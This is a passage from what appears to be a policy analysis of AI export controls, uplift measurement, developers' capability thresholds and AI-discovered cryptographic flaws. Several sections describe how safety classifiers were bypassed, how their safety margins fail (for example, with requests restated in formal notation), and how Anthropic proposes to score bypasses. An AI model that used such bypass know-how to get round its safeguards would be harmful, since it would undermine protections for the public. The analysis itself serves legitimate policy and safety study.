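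The repair suggests that the reported examples involved little uplift. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model and one of the eight that could already produce the demonstration. If Anthropic's tests are right, a user who wanted that demonstration lost almost nothing. The repair's value was in showing that the company could close a gap quickly, and perhaps in preventing other uses of the technique.

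Anthropic had objected from the start to the standard the government seemed to be using. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, and that new releases across the industry would essentially stop if one narrow bypass justified withdrawing a model. It still supported letting the government block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a transparent process based on technical facts. The company has since proposed criteria for scoring how serious a bypass is.

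### Whether access is an export

It isn't obvious that anyone exported Anthropic's model when a user in Seoul typed a question and received an answer, because the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Lutnick's order therefore raised a legal question that would have remained even if every official and engineer had agreed about the bypass.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might have been trying to control.

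| Object of control | Whom it would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign employees who can get at the files | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous outputs | Users who obtain controlled information | Someone has to identify the controlled information |
| Any access to the running model | Every foreign user | Remote use has not traditionally counted as an export |

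Model weights fit most easily under the EAR because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

On access, the text of the regulations favours the critics. A deemed export requires a "release", and a release has to reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user doesn't see the weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access isn't one either. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which advised companies that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

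Commerce's best reply may be distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's capability, access might amount to a gradual release. The Harvard essay responds that handing over object code isn't a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

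That comparison works for a foreign engineer in San Francisco but less well for a user in Seoul, because sending object code abroad can be an export. Distillation also differs from reverse engineering because the person copying the model never gets the original weights, only a model that behaves similarly. A theory about mass questioning would justify limits on how much a customer may ask, but it gives little support for banning questions altogether.

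The government could have argued instead that individual answers are technology. This would have avoided the problem of release, since users clearly receive the answers. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their outputs, and Mayer Brown notes that he didn't identify any item whose development, production or use required the models. A rule about outputs would also have left most of Fable 5's answers unrestricted, since a recipe or a proof about prime numbers doesn't help anyone use a cyber weapon. To justify blocking everything, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

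Other legal routes were no easier. The Treasury already uses sanctions law to restrict certain cloud services to Russia, but the main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. Commerce might have done better with section 744.6, the EAR's rule on support, because it covers services and lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence. That would have avoided any argument about whether the model had been exported. But it would have limited the order to weapons programmes and certain military-intelligence users, far less than Lutnick wanted to control.

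#### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also claimed that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

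Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its own lawyers describe the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, where Shutzer complains that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on whether access is an export. As with Fouchier's licence for the bird-flu paper, the restriction ended before a court could settle whether the government had the power to impose it. The next company to receive such a letter can therefore make much the same arguments, but will have no precedent to cite.

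### Computing power, models and answers in late 2026

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. It would give BIS clearer power to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill is some evidence that the department did not already have this power, as critics of Lutnick's order argue. But legislators also pass bills to settle doubts, and one chamber's vote can't change what an older statute means.

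In November BIS limited some remote access without waiting for Congress. Under an interim rule that took effect on the 19th, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips to any country if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a customer's parent company is headquartered in one of those places. The rule also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips.

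BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". Roughly speaking, this is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, manages about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758.

A Malaysian data centre could therefore rent a Chinese company about 750 of these chips before reaching the threshold. The licence requirement applies to the transfer of the chips, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't need to call remote use an export. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its subject as access to chips and servers. The rule may stop a Chinese company from training a large model abroad, but a single question to a chatbot needs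 a tiny fraction of that computing power, and the threshold doesn't depend on what anyone asks.

Official policy on the models themselves was supposed to be voluntary. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. R Street notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without any published order. The administration had still not published its framework for models in October, and Conner's open questions include who has access to the framework and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

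None of these measures specifies when a model's answer is controlled. When the Law Reform Institute reported its tests, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on outputs, and neither appears to have done so since. Lutnick's letters were about two models, and the November rule is about chips. If a chatbot gives an engineer in Brazil an unpublished design for a fast turntable, the chatbot's developer has to apply definitions that BIS wrote in 2016 for human exporters. The developer can ask the Commerce Department for an opinion, but by then the engineer will already have the design.

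## How uplift is defined, measured and turned into rules for models

The export rules apply equally whether the engineer in Brazil could have worked out the turntable design in an afternoon or would never have managed it. AI developers' safety policies are supposed to depend on that difference, because they tie restrictions to how much a model would help someone cause a disaster. Researchers have tried to measure that help in trials with hundreds of volunteers.

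### The formula

Take one actor, one task and one baseline. The uplift from an output is

U = P(success with the output) − P(success without it).

The subtraction is meaningful only if the actor, task and baseline are the same in both terms. The task also needs a deadline, because an output that only saves time doesn't change whether someone who would have finished eventually succeeds, but it may greatly raise their chance of finishing by a given date.

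Suppose two people each want to break an obsolete cipher. Each must find the theory that exposes the cipher's weakness, design a method based on it, and implement the method as a working program. Assume the steps are independent, so the chance of completing all three is the product of the separate chances. A model then supplies the theory, raising the chance of completing the first step to 1.

| | Theory | Design | Implementation | Success without the model | Success with the theory supplied | Uplift |
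|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.81 | 0.405 |

The same abstract output gives the expert about 25 times as much uplift as the novice. In general, supplying a step that had a chance p of success raises the overall chance of success by (1 − p) times the product of the other steps' chances, so theory gives the most uplift to someone who lacks it and can do everything else.

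As a ratio, however, the novice's uplift is larger. The novice becomes five times as likely to succeed and the expert only twice as likely, so a headline about novices would sound more alarming even though 98% of them still fail.

If the model instead supplies no theory but can turn any sound design into a working program, the novice's chance rises from 0.004 to 0.04 and the expert's from 0.405 to 0.45. The expert gains nine times as much from the theory as from the programming help, while the novice gains more than twice as much from the programming help as from the theory. If both people already have a coding agent, the baseline should include it, and supplying the theory then raises the novice's chance from 0.04 to 0.2. That uplift of 0.16 is ten times the novice's uplift from the same theory without an agent.

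Other sources of help can reduce uplift. If the expert has a colleague with an independent 60% chance of finding the theory, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8. The expert's chance of success without the model is then 0.648, and the uplift from the theory falls from 0.405 to 0.162.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies the chances of completing successive steps, but each chance applies only to people who have completed the earlier ones. That multiplication is always valid, but the same chances may not apply to someone who is given a step they could not have completed. Novices who find the theory unaided are probably the ablest, so their chance of designing a method may be too high for a novice who has only been given the theory.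 But a model that explains the theory well could also improve that novice's chances at the later steps.

Harm to the world depends on more than the uplift for one person. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm from each success. If 1,000 novices and ten experts try to break the cipher, giving them the theory adds about 16 successes among the novices and four among the experts. A government might worry more about the novices, unless the experts would do far more damage with each success.

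### What novices gained in the laboratory and on paper

The largest laboratory trial so far ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff assessed the results without knowing who had used a model.

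The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes the difference could easily be chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model users succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and model users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When the team pooled the tasks after the fact, it estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

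This trial's null result is weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result still makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least with those models. The trial can't show how much the models would have helped an experienced biologist, and it didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

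The participants' accounts help explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a written description. Model users became less confident in the models between the second week and the eighth, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them. In the DNA design task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the novices couldn't recognize these errors.

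Models from roughly the same period helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer rather than in the lab. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Experts had also answered four of the question sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

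The two trials used different people and different measures, so the difference between their results is meaningless. But they fit the cipher example quite well. Models helped greatly with finding and arranging information, and much less with steps done by hand. If the final step is also digital, as in breaking a cipher, the laboratory result gives little reassurance.

### Expert-level answers without much uplift

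Amazon researchers and the firm Nemesys Insights ran a much bigger trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They asked 527 people with limited training to write a plan for an attack in a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. One group used only public tools, another used an unreleased model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

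Unusually, the researchers defined "material" uplift in advance. The improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological scenario met this threshold. The researchers then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the model no longer met the threshold in a repeat test.

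The experts also rated the quality of the model's instruction at expert level or above in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, yet neither field showed material uplift. An excellent answer can still make little difference, either because the reader could have found something nearly as good or because the plan fails for another reason. Evaluators who only grade the quality of a model's answers can't tell how much difference those answers make.

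Some of the scales run from 0 to 100%, so under the 10% rule a plan whose estimated chance of causing mass casualties rose from 1% to 9% would not count as materially better on that measure. Yet that rise would mean 80 more disasters per 1,000 attempts. The figures are also necessarily experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out.

Gupta and colleagues used a separate test to decide whether the model had given actionable guidance. A conversation passed if one of the model's replies contained both an instructional word, such as "steps", and a scientific one, such as "gram". In every field, at least 96% of the plans made with the model's help involved at least one conversation that passed. A soup recipe would probably pass too, while a bare equation that gave an expert the relationship they lacked would fail. The test suits a study in which every conversation is about weapons, but it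 would be poor at finding dangerous abstract content in ordinary use.

Some later tests compare one model with another rather than with the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The median score was zero with both models. Because nobody worked without a model, the trial couldn't measure uplift over ordinary search. It could still put an upper limit on uplift, since uplift can't exceed the chance of success with the model, and the typical participant scored zero. But there was one large outlier, which may matter more than the median because the trial was about rare and dangerous people.

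### Trials with experts

Evidence on experts is thinner, mostly because there are few of them and their time is expensive. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes an exercise in which six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using AI. The pairs had 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist produced better plans than all three teams with one.

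Independent graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. If a working day is eight hours, the teams worked about 36 times as fast as that, which would be a very large uplift in time. But the 72.5 days is a guess, because no team worked without the model. Six teams are also too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer matters, and nobody tested the plans on rice.

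Another of Anthropic's trials did have a comparison group, though a tiny one. Seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. The company reported significant uplift. Across its chemistry tests, it also found that the model helped people more when they knew more chemistry and were better at getting answers from it.

A plausible reason, given in the September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), is that people with some university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell-growing task and found no clear sign that prior experience changed how much the models helped. But all their participants were near-beginners, so their experience varied little.

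Users especially need to be able to judge a model's answers when those answers are formal. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5 made arithmetic mistakes and could not reliably write or check the standard text notation for molecules. It gave derived figures with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up, and the only way to tell was to derive them again. An expert can do that in a few minutes, while a novice may spend a month working from a wrong number. A theorem with a computer-checked proof doesn't need to be derived again, but its reader still has to work out how it can be used.

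### What the developers' thresholds measure

Developers use such evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, beyond which they promise stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model crosses the lower threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The policy gives no number for "significantly" or "serious", and no baseline for this threshold.

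The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapons, and the policy is much more specific about it. It covers harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, caused by a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline for this comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

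Anthropic always measures uplift against a 2023 baseline, so a rival's new model can't make Anthropic's look safer. If the baseline included other companies' current models, five companies could each truthfully report no uplift over the other four.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' published wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a "High" threshold for a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks, leading to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic dropped cyberattacks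 from its thresholds in February 2026 but still tests for them and blocks many cyber requests.

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | A team with money and trained scientists | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
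| OpenAI, cyber "High" | None specified | None stated | Attacks at greater scale, with no figure for damage |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | None specified | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biology. It describes "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices compared with that baseline, but doesn't put a number on "meaningful".

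The difference between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds matters for abstract content. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, mostly from start to finish. A model that produced a major theoretical result about ciphers but could not attack anything would not meet them. It might meet Google DeepMind's if enough skilled attackers could use the result. But someone would have to estimate how many such attackers there are and what they would do, and those are the hardest estimates to make.

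Anterola and colleagues tried to put such estimates on a common scale. They pointed to laws in California and New York as a benchmark for catastrophe, which refer to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. They could build a model for cyberattacks, although they had to assume many of its inputs. They concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support any number.

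Anthropic's judgments about its own models are similarly uncertain. It treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower biological threshold but not the higher one, and called the latter "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. In September it reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, noted how much the September decision depended on labour-intensive tests with people. Such tests are slow compared with model releases. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last laboratory session, while Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months.

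The higher threshold also does not cover models that greatly help experts but cannot replace them. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts working on a new biological weapon and materially increase the team's chance of success. The model stayed below the threshold because it could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. Supplying the theory in the cipher example would likewise be large uplift but not substitution, because it doubles the expert's chance of success without replacing the expert. Anthropic evidently saw the problem, because it restricted advanced biology research in Fable 5 anyway.

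### From a threshold to an answer

A threshold applies to a whole model and doesn't determine which questions the model should answer. Developers handle that through training and filters.

OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models had mainly learned to judge the request and then either answer it fully or refuse. Safe completions scores the answer instead. It penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for serious breaches, and rewards safe answers according to how useful they are. The model therefore learns to help as much as it safely can, sometimes by explaining a subject in general terms without the details. OpenAI's reasoning was that many questions in biology and cybersecurity are safe to answer at a high level but not with detailed, actionable steps.

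This is close to the distinction between abstract formal content and operational content, and it has the same weakness. In the cipher example, the high-level answer gives the theory and withholds the program. That protects against the novice, who still fails 98% of the time, but not against the expert, who wanted only the theory.

The weakness is smaller in practice than the example suggests, because most high-level answers repeat what is in textbooks. An expert already knows this theory, so it is part of the baseline and the uplift is close to zero. The method is risky mainly when the general idea is new or comes from a field the expert doesn't know.

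Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers that also block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. If they started blocking exactly where harm begins, a small mistake could let a dangerous request through. With the margin, someone who gets slightly past a classifier usually gets only a harmless answer.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders.
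- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also need.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Many of these fall within the safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging.

The benign category includes security practices taught in schools or widely available in textbooks and on Wikipedia. This is close to the ITAR's exclusion for principles "commonly taught" in schools, and it presumably leaves the same doubt about whether a week-old result qualifies. Unlike the ITAR, the categories also depend on what other models can do. Anthropic aims to block the search for flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow much of the search for flaws that they can. The same activity can therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model.

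Safeguards with a safety margin also block harmless requests. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that its safeguards would be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the blocks fell more heavily on people who often ask about biology, such as biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If the remaining blocks were enough, most of the earlier ones were unnecessary.

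A better classifier can reduce false alarms without narrowing the margin. According to Anthropic's September system card, the next version had a wider cybersecurity margin than Fable 5 had at launch, yet fewer false alarms. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same model, but Mythos is less restricted, and organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The application process lets Anthropic consider who the user is, which a filter that sees only text can't do reliably.

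Classifiers can also fail to recognise a harmful request that someone has restated in formal notation. Widening the margin may not help much with these failures, because the classifier may place such a request far on the permitted side of the line.

### Scoring a safeguard failure

When somebody does get past a safeguard, the developer has to decide how much it matters. After the government's order of June 2026, Anthropic proposed four criteria and began working on them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

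1. Capability gain: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
2. Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
3. Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

In a later draft, Anthropic combines the four scores into a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result but can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets a zero overall, however broad or easy it is. Going by Anthropic's tests of other models, the bypass that led to the June order would presumably have scored zero.

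Anthropic treats capability gain as another name for uplift, and gives the top score to outputs that are at the level of a domain expert or that significantly speed up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. This standard fits abstract content better than a rule about detailed instructions. The theory of the cipher contains no steps, but it could still score highly because it helps the expert. The score falls if the model produces many candidate answers and the attacker needs expert judgment to pick out the good ones. But sorting through candidates is little obstacle to an expert who can test them quickly, so the rule may understate the danger from mathematical results, which are often much easier to check than to find.

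The breadth score could also mislead. A technique that reveals only one flaw scores zero, even though one flaw in widely used software could do more damage than a hundred flaws in obscure software. Anthropic allows for this by letting reviewers raise the final level when one output is severe enough by itself.

The company illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a user had tricked a model into finding the flaw just before then, the model would have given an attacker something no other tool could. The same output today would provide zero capability gain, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

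So Anthropic measures a bypass against today's tools but its higher biological threshold against the models of 2023. Both choices are defensible. An engineer deciding whether to get up at night to fix a bypass needs to know what it adds now, and a comparison with 2023 would make almost every failure look urgent. But today's tools include other developers' models. If each company releases a model slightly more capable than its rivals' latest, every bypass can score low while the help available to an attacker keeps growing.

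## The tests applied to mathematics and code produced by AI

Anthropic's draft scoring would presumably give Fable 5's exploit demonstration a zero, yet the Commerce Department responded to the same episode by requiring a licence for the whole model. The company and the government were applying different tests, and applying every test to the same outputs makes the differences easier to see. The export rules, the court cases and the developers' policies supply five tests: whether an output is a general principle, whether a listed item requires it, whether it is published or open research, whether a machine can execute it, and how much uplift it gives over a baseline.

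### A theorem about what fast methods cannot do

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October, is about as abstract as AI output gets. It concerns puzzles in which each point must get one of k colours, and each rule links two points so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it can be found easily by trying each colour on one point and following the rules outwards. The problem is harder when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. The proof shows that for any small number ε, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which some colouring obeys at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than a share ε. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also solve a huge family of other problems for which no fast method is known.

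Researchers had worked out many consequences of the theorem before anyone proved it. For example, suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A known fast method always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. The theorem implies that guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard.

An attacker who reads this proof mainly learns which shortcuts are not worth looking for. The proof is also available as a Lean file, like Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

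### HAWK as a paper and as a program

A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls it experimental and credits it to an international team that included Leiden researchers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American cryptographic standards, was considering HAWK, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

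HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. The general theorem was already public, so an attacker had lacked only this one mathematical object.

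The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The person supervising it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management. One of the model's agents rejected the key idea too early as infeasible, but another made it work.

Anthropic says the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half. Cryptographers write the number of steps an attacker needs as a power of 2, and the exponent is the key's strength. Halving it reduces the number of steps to its square root, which is far less than half. A key that should take 2²⁰⁰ steps to break would take 2¹⁰⁰. That is still far out of reach, since a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

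For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, which is a little less than halving. The saving is a factor of

2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million.

Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, estimates that the new attack takes a few hours on a single server. If it takes three hours, the old attack would have taken about 23,000 years on the same server. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, but their users would need keys twice as long to get the security they had expected, and HAWK would lose much of its appeal.

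Anthropic published the full paper with demonstration code. This did little harm because nobody had deployed HAWK. Someone who recovers a test key can forge signatures, but no bank or browser will check them. The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. If the review had missed the flaw and NIST had adopted HAWK, the same symmetry might have been very valuable to an attacker.

### Old keys, a demonstration and a secret

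The widely used RSA system relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two large primes whose product is part of a public key. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, cut the cost of forging signatures for 1,024-bit RSA keys and found a cheaper way to factor them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

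Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports four billion queries for one forgery and a 3.5-fold cut in computing costs. A target that answers 1,000 queries a second would take about 46 days to answer four billion, so a limit on requests might be enough to stop the forger.

*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics chips (GPUs), then factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years of computing. By the standard formula for the best known public method, a 1,024-bit number needs roughly 30 times as much work, or 900 GPU-years. At $2 an hour for each chip, that would cost about $16 million. If the 3.5-fold saving applies to factoring, the cost falls to about $4.5 million. An intelligence service could afford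 either amount, but a criminal group with $5 million could afford only the lower one, and would have to find a 1,024-bit key that still protects something worth that much.

The Fable 5 demonstration, by contrast, was finished code for exploiting one software flaw.

Another set of AI findings became public only in outline. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but not posing "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models.

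### Five tests on six outputs

| Output | General principle? | Required for a listed item? | Published or open research? | Executable? | Uplift over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games proof | Probably, though it is too new for most courses | No | Yes | The Lean file runs, but only checks the proof | None known |
| HAWK paper | No | Possibly, before publication | Yes, since July | Not by itself | None against systems in use |
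| HAWK program | No | Probably, before publication | Yes, since July | Yes | None against systems in use |
| 1,024-bit RSA findings | No | Possibly, before publication | Yes, as far as Google announced them | Once someone has written the software | Some, for well-funded attackers of old keys |
| Fable 5 demonstration | No | Possibly | No | Yes | Almost none if other models count |
| December weaknesses | Possibly, since the flaws are mathematical | Possibly | No | Not publicly known | Possibly large |

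The entries on listed items refer to the Commerce Control List, which covers systems and software designed to defeat cryptography, for instance by recovering keys. HAWK's demonstration code does that, and the symmetry is "peculiarly responsible" for the code's speed, much like technique D in the 400 MHz example. The list also covers some technology for developing software that breaks into computers, but it makes an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities, which might apply to the Fable demonstration.

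No two tests give the same results for all six outputs. The results differ most for HAWK, which resembles a weapon in form and subject but could hurt almost nobody.

### False alarms and misses

An official who exempted general principles and controlled everything else would wrongly restrict the HAWK paper. The more serious mistake would be to exempt results that help attackers. In 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly certain logic problems must get harder as they grow. The refutation doesn't concern any cipher, but researchers have already used it to derive slightly faster attacks on some lattice problems, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent panel of cryptographers. The Unique Games proof is equally general and came from the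 same field and the same company, but it apparently gave attackers no help.

The control list produces a false alarm for HAWK because its entry on defeating cryptography applies whether or not anyone uses the scheme. It would miss the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis because no listed item required that result when OpenAI proved it.

The publication test gives a clear answer for HAWK and the Unique Games proof, but for a reason unrelated to harm. It also flags any private output that meets the definition of technology, however harmless. And it can penalise caution, because a lab that accepts a secrecy restriction loses the EAR's exemption for open research and might need a licence to discuss its own discovery with a foreign employee.

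The executability test wrongly flags both the Lean file and the HAWK program. It would miss a paper like the HAWK one that described an attack on a scheme in daily use, although a coding agent might turn such a paper into a program within days. But executability is good evidence that an attack is real. Anthropic could verify the HAWK attack easily because it runs from start to finish. The company also announced a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The model found the idea in a week, but two researchers needed nearly another month to become confident it was correct. An attacker with only the paper would face a similar delay, so a working program gives some uplift even to an expert who could have written it.

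Uplift fits the six outputs best, but it is much harder to judge before the event. Anthropic's November results on lattices show how much can depend on details that a theorem leaves out. They include an attack by quantum computer on structured lattices, the kind on which several of NIST's new standards rely. Simplifying a little, its running time grows like

n^(c × log₂ n),

where n measures the size of the lattice and c is a constant. This grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, which is why the result alarmed people. At n = 256 the formula gives 2⁶⁴ᶜ steps. If c were 1, that would be 2⁶⁴, the old strength of the smallest HAWK key. If c were 20, it would be 2¹²⁸⁰. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest standard versions, and called its scale "galactic". Nobody could tell this from the headline theorem. The panel also expected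 improvements soon, so an estimate of zero uplift in November might not last.

Subject matter is an even worse guide. In late November rumours spread that an AI lab had found a fast way to factor large numbers, and people identified six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source. The papers only proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, how long an existing factoring method takes, as a security executive explained in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), and they did not make factoring faster.

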